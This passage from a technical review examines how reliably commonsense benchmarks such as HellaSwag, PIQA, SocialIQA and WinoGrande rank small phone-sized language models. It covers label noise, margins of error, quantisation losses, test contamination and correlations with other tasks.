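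Removing flawed questions would still leave some well-written SocialIQA questions without a single right answer. In one, Kai gives Ash some bread so that they can make a sandwich, and the model must choose how Kai would feel afterwards. Two of the options are "glad they helped" and "good they get something to eat", and a kind person might feel both. In another, Sydney wakes up and gets dressed. The options for what Sydney will want to do next include going to the pool and going to work, but the text gives no reason to prefer either.

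The majority rule doesn't prevent this. If three of the five workers checking a question choose the official answer, the question stays in the test even though two disagreed. A model that gives the same answer as those two is then marked wrong, although many people would give that answer.

*A noise audit of human-labeled benchmarks for machine commonsense reasoning* (Kejriwal, Santos and colleagues, 2024) measured how much such inconsistency affects scores. Noise in the human labels changed estimated performance by almost 10% in some cases, and ChatGPT's by more than 4%. Developers of small models often report improvements smaller than that.

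Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *A large-scale evaluation of commonsense knowledge in humans and large language models*, dropped the idea of a correct answer altogether. They used ratings of 4,407 statements by 2,046 people, with about 23 people per statement. For each statement, a person answered whether they agreed with it and whether they thought most other people would. The researchers combined the answers into a score for the statement:

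$$m = \sqrt{c \times a}, \qquad c = |2p - 1|$$

Here $p$ is the share of people who agree with the statement, so $c$ is 0 when people split evenly and 1 when they are unanimous. $a$ is the share of people who correctly predicted the majority view. Of 22 people who rated the statement that experience is imperative to run a country, 19 agreed, so $c = 0.73$. All but one predicted the majority view, so $a = 0.95$ and the statement's score is 0.83. By contrast, only 12 of 21 people agreed that eighty percent of success is showing up.

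Nguyen and colleagues then split the people at random into two halves, scored every statement separately in each half and compared the scores. The correlation was 0.60, where 1 would mean the two halves had matching patterns of scores. People therefore differ quite a lot in what they consider common sense, though some of the mismatch is chance because each half had only about 11 ratings per statement. The Spearman–Brown formula, a standard correction for this, puts the reliability of the full sample at about 0.75.

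People agreed more about statements of fact than about opinions, and more about the physical world than about social life. This fits the human scores of 95% on PIQA and 87% on SocialIQA. It supports treating PIQA's answers as right or wrong, and is a reason for more caution with SocialIQA. But the social statements included many sayings that people can easily dispute, such as one about justice and force. People can agree much more easily on the best of three reactions to spilled food, so the 0.60 figure probably exaggerates the disagreement over SocialIQA's questions.

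The researchers also had 35 language models rate the same statements, and measured how often each model agreed with the human majority and predicted it correctly. Within a model family, models with ten times as many parameters scored 8.6 points higher on average. But 25 of the models, including some of the largest, scored below the median person, while Mistral-7B did about as well as much larger commercial models. A small model can therefore be close to ordinary opinion even if it scores lower on benchmarks with fixed answers.

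This test takes little compute, since a model only has to give the probabilities of "yes" and "no" for two questions per statement. Its results depend on who rated the statements, in this case workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk. A developer with users elsewhere could collect ratings from those users instead, but would need about 20 people per statement to match the original study.

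## How well the scores tell small models apart

A test with many flawed questions can still rank models correctly if the gaps between the models' scores are larger than the noise. For current small models, this is true of HellaSwag and ARC-Easy but much less true of PIQA, WinoGrande and SocialIQA.

### Scores for current models

The MobileMoE paper has the most useful recent scores because Chen and colleagues ran every model themselves with the same program. The table lists the base models in their comparison that came out in 2025 or 2026. The scores are percentage accuracies from log-likelihood scoring in the continuation format with no worked examples.

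| Model (billions of parameters) | HellaSwag | PIQA | SocialIQA | WinoGrande | ARC-Easy | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chance level | 25 | 50 | 33 | 50 | 25 | 50 (always "yes": 62) |
| Gemma 3 270M (0.3) | 41.4 | 68.3 | 40.2 | 53.7 | 56.8 | 58.3 |
| Qwen3.5 0.8B (0.7) | 54.9 | 71.3 | 42.1 | 59.9 | 67.6 | 74.6 |
| Gemma 3 1B (1.0) | 62.2 | 74.9 | 42.9 | 58.8 | 72.2 | 66.6 |
| MobileLLM-Pro (1.1) | 66.2 | 76.6 | 48.4 | 63.2 | 76.6 | 77.5 |
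| MobileMoE-S (1.3) | 58.9 | 75.4 | 46.8 | 58.6 | 73.9 | 60.2 |
| OLMo 2 1B (1.5) | 68.4 | 75.9 | 44.0 | 65.0 | 73.4 | 62.9 |
| Qwen3.5 2B (1.9) | 65.9 | 74.7 | 43.5 | 64.6 | 71.4 | 69.4 |
| MobileMoE-M (2.8) | 68.3 | 77.5 | 50.2 | 61.6 | 79.4 | 75.1 |
| MobileMoE-L (5.3) | 74.6 | 80.0 | 54.3 | 68.2 | 81.7 | 75.7 |

The table has no QNLI column because Chen and colleagues didn't run that test, and SLM-Bench's QNLI scores come from fine-tuned models. Anyone who wants a comparable QNLI score for a current small model will probably have to run the test.

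Chat tuning can change how models rank. The base version of MobileLLM-Pro beats the base version of Gemma 3 1B on all six tests, but after chat tuning it trails Gemma on four of them. MobileLLM-Pro's ARC-Easy score falls from 76.6% to 52.7% and its HellaSwag score from 66.2% to 52.2%. Tuning may have changed how the model rates plain continuations without removing its knowledge of science, but a developer who chose a chat model from the base scores would expect the wrong model to score higher on those four tests.

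### Reading a score against chance

The chance-adjusted score is the share of the distance between guessing and a perfect score that a model has covered. If $a$ is the accuracy and $c$ the chance level, it is

$$\frac{a - c}{1 - c}$$

SmolLM2-135M, a 2024 model with 135 million parameters, scores 68.4% on PIQA, 51.3% on WinoGrande and 42.1% on HellaSwag without worked examples, according to its model card, Hugging Face's *SmoLLM2 135M*. Adjusted for guessing, the scores are 37 for PIQA, 23 for HellaSwag and 3 for WinoGrande. The model is therefore weakest on WinoGrande, where it does little better than guessing, even though its raw score is lowest on HellaSwag.

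For BoolQ, it is better to replace $c$ with 62.2%, the accuracy of always answering "yes". OLMo 2 1B then scores 2, MobileLLM-Pro scores 40, and Gemma 3 270M and MobileMoE-S score below zero.

Adjusted scores also make it easy to compare sources. Universal Computing Research's *Compact Language Model Index*, a ranking of very small models, gives Gemma 3 270M 21.9 on HellaSwag, 37.0 on PIQA and 43.0 on ARC-Easy. Converting Chen and colleagues' accuracies to adjusted scores gives 21.9, 36.6 and 42.4.

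### Sampling error

A test's questions are a sample of the many that its makers could have written, so a score would change somewhat with a different sample. For accuracy $p$ on $n$ questions, the 95% margin of error is

$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

On WinoGrande, with 1,267 questions and an accuracy of 60%, the standard error is 0.0138 and the 95% margin is 2.7 points either way. On HellaSwag, with 10,042 questions and an accuracy of 70%, the margin is 0.9 points. The margin for the gap between two models is about 1.4 times as large if their errors are independent, because both scores have sampling error.

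The nine models in the table above form 36 pairs. The next table shows how many of those pairs have a gap smaller than the margin. The margins assume a typical accuracy for these models on each test, from 45% on SocialIQA to 75% on PIQA and ARC-Easy.

| Benchmark | Questions | Margin for one score | Margin for a gap | Best minus worst model | Pairs inside the margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 10,042 | 0.9 | 1.3 | 33.2 | 2 of 36 |
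| BoolQ | 3,270 | 1.6 | 2.2 | 19.2 | 5 of 36 |
| ARC-Easy | 2,376 | 1.7 | 2.5 | 24.9 | 6 of 36 |
| SocialIQA | 1,954 | 2.2 | 3.1 | 14.1 | 11 of 36 |
| PIQA | 1,838 | 2.0 | 2.8 | 11.7 | 15 of 36 |
| WinoGrande | 1,267 | 2.7 | 3.8 | 14.5 | 15 of 36 |

HellaSwag separates these models best, partly because it has the most questions and its scores are far apart. On PIQA, six of the nine models score between 74.7% and 77.5%, although the largest of the six has almost three times as many parameters as the smallest. Ranking those six by PIQA score would mean very little.

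Hugging Face's model card for SmolLM2-135M compares it with its predecessor, SmolLM-135M. The two models score the same on PIQA and WinoGrande. The newer model leads by 0.9 points on HellaSwag, but the margin of error for the difference is about 1.4 points. None of these three results is good evidence that the newer model is better.

### Comparing answers question by question

The margins above are too cautious when both models answer the same questions, because both tend to get the easy ones right and the hard ones wrong. A paired comparison uses only the questions on which exactly one of them is right. If model A alone is right on $b$ questions and model B alone on $c$, the margin for the gap is

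$$1.96 \times \frac{\sqrt{b + c - (b-c)^2/n}}{n}$$

Suppose, with invented numbers, that model A alone is right on 100 WinoGrande questions and model B alone on 70, so A leads by 2.4 points. This lead is within the independent margin of 3.8 points but exceeds the paired margin of 2.0, so it is probably real. If the models disagreed more often, with A alone right on 215 questions and B alone on 185, the lead would be the same but the paired margin would be 3.1. Paired comparison therefore helps most with similar models, such as two versions of one model.

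Universal Computing Research uses a paired bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a random set of questions from the original ones and recomputes the gap between two models' scores. In its index, Gemma 3 270M scores 38.9 overall (interval 37.8 to 39.9) and SmolLM2-135M scores 37.8 (36.7 to 38.8). The intervals overlap, but the paired comparison still ranks Gemma third and SmolLM2 fourth. LFM2 350M and Qwen2.5 0.5B, with 43.2 and 43.0, share first and second place, although LFM2 leads by 11 adjusted points on ARC-Easy and Qwen by four on HellaSwag.

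Few developers publish their models' answers to individual questions, so readers of a model card usually can't make this comparison. They have to use the wider margin or run both models themselves.

### Floors and ceilings

A test can't tell models apart when they all score near chance or near the maximum. CodeSOTA's *Small English language models* lists eleven models with about 110 to 160 million parameters, most of them from 2024 or earlier. Their HellaSwag scores range from 26.3% to 45.5%, but their WinoGrande scores range only from 49.5% to 53.2%. OPT-125M, a Meta model from 2022 that ranks fifth overall, has the highest WinoGrande score.

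WinoGrande adds mostly noise to an average for models of this size, but CodeSOTA still counts it as a fifth of its overall average. WinoGrande's sampling error alone can move that average by half a point, while each model from fifth to ninth place leads the next by less than 0.4 points.

The scoring program can also create part of a floor. Hugging Face's card for SmolLM2-360M, as reproduced by the model-hosting company FriendliAI, gives 52.5% on WinoGrande, an adjusted score of 5. In the MobileMoE paper, Chen and colleagues measured 59.0% for the same model, an adjusted score of 18. Both used no worked examples, and both got 71.7% on PIQA. Hugging Face used lighteval and Chen and colleagues used lm-eval, and the two programs probably score the WinoGrande sentence differently. The WinoGrande scores for the eleven models in the CodeSOTA list, and the score of 3 for SmolLM2-135M, also came from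 lighteval, so they may slightly understate these models' ability.

Even a tiny model can beat chance on PIQA. In the Compact Language Model Index, GPT-S, with only 1.4 million parameters, has an adjusted score of 10.3 on PIQA (about 55% accuracy) and 2.5 on HellaSwag. A model that small can hardly have learned much physics, so the first few points above chance on PIQA probably come from simple patterns in the wording.

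The largest phone models score near the maximum on ARC-Easy when they answer in writing. In tests by Srivastava and colleagues, Phi-3.5 and the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 both scored above 95%, and the 0.9-point gap between them is within the margin of error of 1.2 points. On ARC-Challenge they are 3.6 points apart, which is outside its margin of 2.6 points. Srivastava and colleagues ran each test three times and report a spread of 0.2 points or less, but this includes only the variation between runs, not sampling error.

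### What happens at 4 bits

Phones usually run quantised models, but most published scores come from 16-bit versions. Rahimov (2026), in *Capability-Specific Degradation of Quantized Small Language Models*, released the raw results of June 2026 runs that compare the two for seven instruction-tuned models with 1 to 4 billion parameters. Chen and colleagues made a similar comparison for MobileMoE, but continued training their models at 4 bits to adjust them to the lower precision. The table shows one model from each source. GSM8K is a set of school arithmetic word problems.

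| Test | SmolLM2-1.7B, 16 bits | 4 bits | MobileMoE-S, 16 bits | 4 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 72.5 | 70.8 | 56.5 | 53.5 |
| ARC-Challenge | 53.2 | 51.7 | 43.1 | 43.3 |
| GSM8K (arithmetic) | 49.1 | 40.2 | 52.2 | 40.8 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 47.9 | 47.7 | 54.1 | not reported |

Arithmetic scores fell by 9 points in one model and 11 in the other, while HellaSwag scores fell by 2 or 3. A developer who checked only HellaSwag would miss most of the decline. Instruction following did not change measurably in SmolLM2, but each score has a margin of error of about 4 points either way.

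The effect of quantisation varies between models. Rahimov found that all seven models lost between 1.7% and 5.1% of their 16-bit score on HellaSwag. Changes in arithmetic scores ranged from a gain of 2.6% to a loss of 18.1%, and changes in instruction following from a gain of 1.2% to a loss of 11.8%. The order of abilities from most to least affected was only weakly similar between models, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.29, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Rahimov used one quantisation method and ran each test once.

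Relative losses flatter multiple-choice tests, because a model reduced to guessing would still get 25% on HellaSwag and about 0% on GSM8K. Zhou, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Quantization Degradation in Large Language Models*, correct for this by subtracting the chance level before comparing the scores. A "retention" of 100% means that a model kept its whole lead over guessing. They quantised the Qwen3 models with a common method called GPTQ and got these figures:

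| Precision and type of task | Qwen3 0.6B | Qwen3 1.7B | Qwen3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 bits, average of all three types | 71% | 81% | 95% |
| 3 bits, commonsense | 55% | 70% | 85% |
| 3 bits, knowledge | 16% | 39% | 66% |
| 3 bits, reasoning | 21% | 24% | 66% |

Commonsense scores still fall least after the correction, so guessing doesn't explain the whole difference. But the smallest models' scores drop a lot even at 4 bits. Two models with equal 16-bit scores may score very differently on a phone if one is much smaller. Zhou and colleagues attribute part of this to rounding errors building up from layer to layer, an effect they found to be weaker in larger models.

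The quantisation method also matters. At 3 bits, the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 kept 39% of its lead over guessing with simple rounding and 89% with a more elaborate method called SPQR.

These effects are smaller than some differences caused by scoring method. In *Which Quantization Should I Use?* (2026), the same 5-bit version of Llama 3.1 8B gets 57.4% on HellaSwag from the raw sum and 72.6% after length normalisation. If two sources score differently, comparing a 16-bit result from one with a 4-bit result from the other could therefore make quantisation look much more or less harmful than it is.

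### Test questions in the training data

Contamination can put a model ahead without making it better. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) used a strict check for it on four public base models, all larger than phone models. Each model received some worked examples and a test question, and could keep writing after its answer. The check counted a question as leaked if it was not in the prompt but the model wrote it out word for word, with its options and correct answer.

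None of the four models recited a HellaSwag or PIQA question, and only one recited any ARC-Easy questions, fewer than 0.1% of them. The models recited 13% to 14% of WinoGrande questions, but a model that has just read one sentence of a pair can produce the other by changing a word or two. The researchers did not test BoolQ, SocialIQA or QNLI.

Other tests had leaked much more. Baidu's ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base recited 85% of OpenBookQA, one of the eight tests in the LLaMA list, and 80% of GSM8K. When the researchers counted every leaked question as wrong, its average over 20 benchmarks fell from 85.2 to 68.6, and it dropped from first to last of the four models. Leaked answers can therefore raise an average that mixes OpenBookQA with the cleaner tests. A clean result is weaker evidence than a recited question, because a model may have learned from test questions that it doesn't recite.

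Some developers of small models search their training text for test questions. *FLUX* (2026), which covers models with 530 million to 3 billion parameters, reports a search of 62 million documents that found 82 HellaSwag questions and 8 PIQA questions. The developers removed the 243 documents that overlapped with any of nine tests. Searches for exact wording miss paraphrases. To catch reworded copies, *IronLLM* (2026), which describes a family of models for edge devices, also compares embeddings of the fine-tuning instructions with embeddings of the test questions.

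Overlap with training data has to be interpreted differently for BoolQ, because its passages come from Wikipedia. *The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* reports matching text for 3% to 11% of BoolQ items in samples of four training collections. A model that has seen a passage still has to find the answer, since the web page doesn't contain the question or its "yes" or "no" label.

Training on related text can raise scores even when the test questions haven't leaked. *Gaperon* (2025), on a family of English and French models, found that models with strong HellaSwag scores did up to 15 points better on the WikiHow questions than on the ActivityNet ones, while the Gaperon models did about equally well on both. Some of the large gaps between models on HellaSwag may therefore come from how much how-to writing each developer collected. *Gaperon* also found that some filters for high-quality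 text raise the share of leaked test questions in the text they keep.

### Training text that resembles the test

*The Lexical Imprint of Pre-training Data* measures a more general form of this effect with unigram cross-entropy, which depends only on how often each word occurs. If $Q(w)$ is a word's share of the benchmark's text and $P(w)$ is its share of the training text, the measure is

$$-\sum_{w} Q(w) \log_2 P(w)$$

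A word that makes up a thousandth of the training text contributes about 10 bits each time it appears in the benchmark, and a word that makes up a millionth contributes about 20. A low average means the benchmark's words are common in the training text.

The researchers trained models with about 3.4 billion parameters from scratch on equal amounts of text from three web collections. On all eight benchmarks they plotted, including HellaSwag, PIQA, ARC-Easy and SocialIQA, collections with lower cross-entropy gave higher accuracy. The collections also differ in quality and style, so this comparison alone can't show that the words caused the gain.

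In a second experiment, the researchers kept the 20% of documents in one collection that best matched the vocabulary of seven tests, including HellaSwag, PIQA and ARC-Easy. They trained a model with 1.3 billion parameters on 70 billion tokens from this selection and another on a random sample of the same size. The model trained on the selection averaged 4.1 points higher on the seven tests. When they removed documents that contained test questions and repeated the selection, the gain was still 3.4 points, so leaked questions explain only a small part of it.

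With a different source collection, the gain was 2.7 points on the seven tests and 0.8 on four others, which included BoolQ and SocialIQA. The 0.8-point gain is within the variation between training runs. A developer's choice of web pages can therefore produce a lead of 3 or 4 points on HellaSwag and PIQA with little sign of improvement on other tests. The researchers treat their gains as an upper limit because they chose the documents with the tests in mind. A developer who picks training data by the HellaSwag scores of models trained on it does something similar, though less directly.

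### Comparing versions of one model

The scores are more reliable when a developer compares versions of one model during training. The program, prompt and precision stay the same, the developer has every answer both versions gave and can compare them question by question, and many flaws in the questions affect both versions alike. HellaSwag and ARC-Easy suit this best because their scores start to rise in very small models and leave room for improvement. Lu and colleagues found that five worked examples barely changed HellaSwag and PIQA scores in models from 2022 to 2024, so a developer can usually leave them out.

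Training adds its own noise, because two runs of the same recipe with different random starting values produce different models. In the word-overlap experiments, the standard deviation between such runs reached 0.5 points for the average of the seven target tests and 1.4 points for the average of the other four. Liu and colleagues adopted MobileLLM's activation function after a 1.3-point gain on an eight-test average, a gain worth confirming with a second run.

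HellaSwag also stops being a useful measure of progress before training ends. After pre-training, when Chen and colleagues trained MobileMoE-S on more text about mathematics, code and general knowledge, its HellaSwag score fell from 60.5% to 58.9%. Its ARC-Easy score rose from 67.5% to 73.9% over the same stage, and its score on MMLU, the broad knowledge test, rose from 33.5% to 43.7%.

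## How well the scores predict other language tasks

Criterion validity concerns whether a phone model that beats another on a benchmark such as HellaSwag, by more than the margin of error, will also be better at other tasks. In August 2026, Gevers and Daelemans published probably the most direct test of this for small-model benchmarks. HellaSwag, PIQA, SocialIQA and WinoGrande scores consistently predicted results on two of eight other language tasks and were weak or mixed predictors of the other six.

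### Comparing two rankings

Developers mostly use benchmarks to choose between models, so it matters whether the benchmark and the task put the models in the same order. Spearman's rank correlation measures this. It is 1 if the two orders are identical, −1 if one is the reverse of the other and about 0 if they are unrelated. When no models tie, the formula is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6 \sum d_i^2}{n(n^2 - 1)}$$

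where $n$ is the number of models and $d_i$ is the difference between model $i$'s two ranks. Here is an invented case with six models:

| Model | A | B | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rank on the benchmark | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Rank on the task | 3 | 1 | 5 | 2 | 6 | 4 |
| Squared difference | 4 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 1 | 4 |

The squared differences add up to 18, so the correlation is 1 − 108/210, or about 0.49. A developer who picked the model that scored best on the benchmark would get the third-best model for the task.

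A correlation from only six models is also weak evidence, since about 18% of random orders of them would agree with the benchmark at least this well. With 23 models, a correlation stronger than about 0.41 in either direction would occur by chance less than 5% of the time.

### The models and the tasks

Gevers and Daelemans tested 23 open models from six families: Pythia, OPT, Llama 3, Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Mistral. The models have 1 to 72 billion parameters, and 15 of them have 9 billion or fewer. The nine Pythia and OPT models are base models, and the other 14 are instruction-tuned.

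Each model was tested on the four benchmarks, a revised version of each (WinoWhat, GoldenSwag, the filtered SocialIQA and a paraphrased PIQA) and eight tasks that depend on unstated everyday knowledge. The margins in the table are for a single model with 50% accuracy.

| Task | What the model has to work out | Items | Margin of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | What someone believes when they are mistaken | 192 | ±7 |
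| CEI | What a speaker feels | 31 | ±18 |
| SARC7 | Which kind of sarcasm a remark contains | about 100 | ±10 |
| Implicature | What a sentence suggests without stating it | 121 | ±9 |
| Presupposition | What a sentence takes for granted | 201 | ±7 |
| Indirect Requests | Whether a remark is really a request | 64 | ±12 |
| TimeDial | Which time expression fits a conversation | 60 | ±13 |
| TRIP | Which events are physically possible | about 100 | ±10 |

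Some of the sets are small because the researchers removed ambiguous, unnatural or near-duplicate items by hand. They also ran three control tests that need little common sense: parts of BLiMP (grammar), parts of MMLU-Redux (algebra, logic and college mathematics) and GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science).

### Which tasks the benchmarks predicted

The four benchmarks had significant positive correlations with False Beliefs and TRIP. The strongest correlation that Gevers and Daelemans quote is 0.88, between WinoGrande and False Beliefs. Accuracy on SARC7 also correlated with the benchmarks, but macro-F1 did so less consistently. Macro-F1 is the average of separate scores for each answer label, so a model can't do well by overusing a common label.

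None of the positive correlations with CEI, Presupposition, TimeDial or Indirect Requests remained significant after the researchers corrected for testing many pairs at once. For Implicature, several macro-F1 correlations were significantly negative, so models with better commonsense scores tended to do worse on it.

The next table shows averages over all eight tasks, using accuracy. The overlap column is the number of models in the top three on both the benchmark and the task, divided by the number in the top three on either. One shared model gives 0.2 and two give 0.5. The last row shows the averages expected from two unrelated rankings of 23 models.

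| Benchmark | Average correlation | Average shift in rank | Overlap of the top three |
|---|---|---|---|
| PIQA | 0.38 | 5.7 | 0.21 |
| WinoGrande | 0.34 | 5.7 | 0.25 |
| HellaSwag | 0.34 | 5.9 | 0.10 |
| SocialIQA | 0.28 | 6.3 | 0.20 |
| Unrelated orders | 0 | 7.7 | 0.08 |

A model's rank typically differed by about six places between a benchmark and a task, compared with nearly eight if the two rankings were unrelated. HellaSwag separates small models more reliably than the other benchmarks, but its top three models overlapped with the tasks' top three hardly more than expected by chance. The averages hide the good results for False Beliefs and TRIP. Some of the difference in rank is noise, because a 31-item test can't rank 23 models precisely.

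### General ability as an explanation

Two tests can correlate without measuring the same skill, because a model with more parameters and better training data usually does better on almost everything. A spelling test might therefore predict scores on False Beliefs too. Gevers and Daelemans found signs of this in their control tests. Scores on MMLU-Redux, which here consisted of mathematics and logic, also predicted scores on False Beliefs, and BLiMP scores predicted accuracy on TimeDial.

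A further analysis used partial correlations, which rank the models on both tests, remove the part of each ranking that size, family and control scores can explain, and correlate what is left. No benchmark correlated significantly with any task after this step, although a few estimates, especially for HellaSwag with TRIP, were still large.

This is weaker evidence against the benchmarks than it sounds. Removing the effect of family leaves only differences between models of the same family. These are mostly differences in size, which the method also removes. With only 23 models, the analysis could easily miss a real effect of moderate strength.

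The benchmarks' subject labels were also poor guides to which tasks their scores would predict. If SocialIQA measured social understanding in particular, its scores should predict performance on tasks about beliefs and emotions better than on tasks about physical events. Across all the benchmarks and tasks, however, scores correlated less strongly when the benchmark and task had the same subject than when their subjects differed. Physical and event-related tests came closest to the expected pattern, but not consistently.

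Other studies find that models that score higher on one test tend to score higher on others. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, collected published scores for 39 models from 2019 to 2025. Eight of the benchmarks, including HellaSwag, ARC and WinoGrande, had enough models in common to compare. All 28 correlations between them were positive, averaging 0.82. The lowest was 0.42, between WinoGrande and the competition mathematics test MATH.

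Time explains some of this agreement, since models improved on most tests between 2019 and 2025. Krakauer checked this on five tests that are not among the seven benchmarks here. A single combined score accounted for 90% of the variation between 19 models, and 77% after he removed the trend over time, so models from the same period also differ in general ability. *Improving LLM Leaderboards with Psychometrical Methodology* (2025) also found a single general factor in leaderboard scores.

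General ability may now explain less of the variation in models' scores. On four tests, the combined score accounted for 92% of the variation among models released from March 2023 to March 2024, but only 64% among those released from September 2024 on, when models that reason at length before answering began to appear. Krakauer treats the 64% figure as provisional because it is based on only four models.

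### Where BoolQ and QNLI fit

Gevers and Daelemans left out BoolQ, QNLI and ARC-Easy. Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, covered the first two in a study of 60 instruction-tuned models on 44 tasks. They used factor analysis, which looks for a few underlying abilities that could explain why some scores rise and fall together. A test's loading on a factor shows how closely its scores follow that ability, with 1 as the maximum in this study. They found eight factors, and three of the seven benchmarks landed on different ones:

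| Benchmark | Loading | Tests on the same factor |
|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 0.79 | Sentiment, paraphrase and general language tests |
| QNLI | 0.92 | RTE (whether one sentence implies another) and tests of grammar and bias |
| BoolQ | 0.84 | Medical exam questions, OpenBookQA and legal questions |

It is surprising that BoolQ, a reading test, groups with medical and science exams. Those exams mostly reward stored knowledge, so the grouping fits the suspicion that models answer some BoolQ questions from memory. The separate factors are also a reason not to guess one of these scores from another when a model card leaves it out.

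HellaSwag was one of the most redundant of the 44 tasks, along with two tests of sentiment. Maimon and colleagues could largely predict its scores from scores on the other tasks, and dropping it barely changed the factors. A developer who already runs a broad set of tests therefore learns little from adding HellaSwag. It may still be useful to someone who can run only one or two tests, because it reflects what many other tests measure.

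Maimon and colleagues' method keeps the factors uncorrelated, which spreads any general ability across several of them. Finding eight factors is therefore consistent with the evidence for general ability.

### Predicting a family the formula has not seen

Developers often want to know about a new model from a family that nobody has studied. Gevers and Daelemans imitated this with leave-one-family-out prediction:

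1. They set aside all the models from one family, such as Qwen 2.5.
2. They fitted a formula to the other five families that predicted a model's task score from its size and its average on the control tests.
3. They used the formula to predict the task score of each model they had set aside.
4. They repeated this for every family, which gave one prediction for each of the 23 models.
5. They did it all again with the average commonsense score added to the formula, first from the original benchmarks, then from the revised ones, then from both.

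Leaving out a whole family matters because its models share training data and methods. Otherwise, a formula fitted to two Qwen models could reflect that Qwen models do well rather than anything about the benchmarks.

The measure of success was $R^2$:

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum (y_i - \hat{y}_i)^2}{\sum (y_i - \bar{y})^2}$$

Here $y_i$ is a model's real score, $\hat{y}_i$ is its predicted score and $\bar{y}$ is the average real score. A perfect formula gets 1. A formula that does only as well as guessing the average for every model gets 0, and a worse one gets a negative number.

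For three tasks, the formula with commonsense scores had a positive $R^2$ on both measures. The table gives the best of the three versions. The last column is calculated from the improvements Gevers and Daelemans report.

| Task | $R^2$ for accuracy | $R^2$ for macro-F1 | Accuracy $R^2$ without commonsense scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| False Beliefs | 0.48 | 0.27 | −0.28 |
| TRIP | 0.45 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
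| Presupposition | 0.24 | 0.08 | not given |

An $R^2$ of 0.48 makes the typical error about 28% smaller than always guessing the average, which is useful but far from precise. Implicature and Indirect Requests had a positive $R^2$ only for macro-F1, and TimeDial only for accuracy. For CEI and SARC7, every version with commonsense scores did worse than guessing the average.

The gains for False Beliefs and TRIP are the best evidence that commonsense scores add information beyond model size and the control tests. But the control tests probably measured general ability poorly in the weaker models. Small models score close to chance on GPQA, and probably on formal logic and abstract algebra, so those tests barely distinguish between them, whereas HellaSwag and PIQA do. Some of the gain may therefore come from measuring general ability better instead of measuring common sense. Choosing the best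 of three formulas after seeing the results also inflates the figures slightly.

Gevers and Daelemans suggest that False Beliefs and TRIP were predicted well because they resemble the benchmarks. In both tasks, the model picks the option that fits a character's beliefs or a series of physical changes, while Implicature and Indirect Requests depend more on a speaker's intent. Scoring may also have affected predictability, since the researchers used calibrated scores for CEI, SARC7, Implicature and Presupposition but not for the benchmarks. Of those four tasks, only Presupposition was predictable on both measures.

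### Why cleaner versions did not predict better

Gevers and Daelemans found that none of the four revised benchmarks was reliably better than its original at predicting performance on other tasks.

Removing faulty questions can change a ranking only if the faults affect some models more than others. HellaSwag's faults mostly affect models in the same way. *Who Benchmarks the Benchmarks?* reports that Llama 3.2 1B scored 62% overall, 59% on questions with language errors in the context, and 65% on questions with language errors in a wrong ending. The other models followed similar trends. Clues in the endings also helped all ten models.

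The cleaned tests also share questions with the originals. All of GoldenSwag comes from HellaSwag, and the filtered SocialIQA keeps about 70% of the original questions. Models from 1 to 72 billion parameters differ so much in ability that even a large change in the questions may not reorder them. The SocialIQA filter reordered GPT-4 and o1, but they were only a point apart on the full set.

WinoWhat was the one revision that ranked the models very differently, and it predicted False Beliefs much worse than WinoGrande did (a correlation of 0.35, against 0.88). This doesn't prove that WinoGrande is the more valid test of reference. Many of the weaker models score only a few points above 50% on WinoWhat, where the margin of error is about three points, so their order is partly due to chance. That noise lowers the ranking's correlation with any other test, even if WinoWhat's questions are better.

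Cleaning can still give a more accurate estimate of how often a model is right, and it could matter more when a developer compares two very similar models.

### How much weight the study can bear

Small task sets make correlations look weaker because their scores are noisier. The observed correlation is roughly the true one multiplied by the square root of the product of the two tests' reliabilities, where a reliability of 1 means no noise. With invented numbers, a true correlation of 0.8 between a benchmark with a reliability of 0.95 and a task with a reliability of 0.4 would appear as about 0.49. The poor result for CEI, which has 31 items, is therefore almost no evidence about the benchmarks. But size can't explain the whole pattern, because TRIP was predictable with only about 100 items, while Implicature has more and was not.

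Gevers and Daelemans scored every test by log-likelihood, which kept the comparison uniform. Using one scoring method could also make the benchmarks and tasks agree more than they otherwise would, because a model suited to it would do better on both. The study did not test whether the benchmarks predict the quality of the text that instruction-tuned models generate, which is what their users read.

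The newest models in the study date from 2024, but the wide range of model sizes is a bigger limitation for a developer choosing a language model to run on a phone. Correlations are usually strongest when the models differ widely, and models of 1 to 4 billion parameters from the same year differ much less. Within such a group, the 0.88 correlation between WinoGrande and False Beliefs would probably be lower.

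Unfamiliar formats are another possible reason for weak correlations. *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks* (2026) reports that the same models can rank quite differently on two sets of mathematics problems, GSM8K and MathQA. The rankings agreed much better after each model had some training on the test without labelled examples. If the same is true of tasks like SARC7, a benchmark may predict a model's performance after fine-tuning better than its performance before it. Nobody appears to have tested this for the seven benchmarks.

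### Agreement with human preferences

Chatbot Arena is a website where people ask two anonymous models the same question and vote for the better answer. It turns the votes into Elo ratings, which researchers often use to measure what people want from a chatbot.

In *MixEval*, Ni, Xue and colleagues (2024) compared Arena ratings with scores from public leaderboards. The rank correlation was 0.37 for BoolQ and 0.58 for ARC-Easy, compared with 0.78 for the arithmetic problems in GSM8K. They also report that only one of eight specialised benchmarks had a correlation above 0.5. That one must be GSM8K, so the correlations for PIQA and SocialIQA, which they also class as specialised, can't have been above 0.5. *Towards Multilingual LLM Evaluation for European Languages* (2024) gives some support to the ARC-Easy result. It found strong correlations between scores on translated ARC questions and Arena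 ratings across 17 models.

Averaging several benchmarks doesn't necessarily improve prediction. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reports a correlation of −0.15 between Arena ratings and Hugging Face's leaderboard average, which included HellaSwag and WinoGrande. That comparison covers nine models, so the true correlation could be anywhere from about −0.7 to 0.6.

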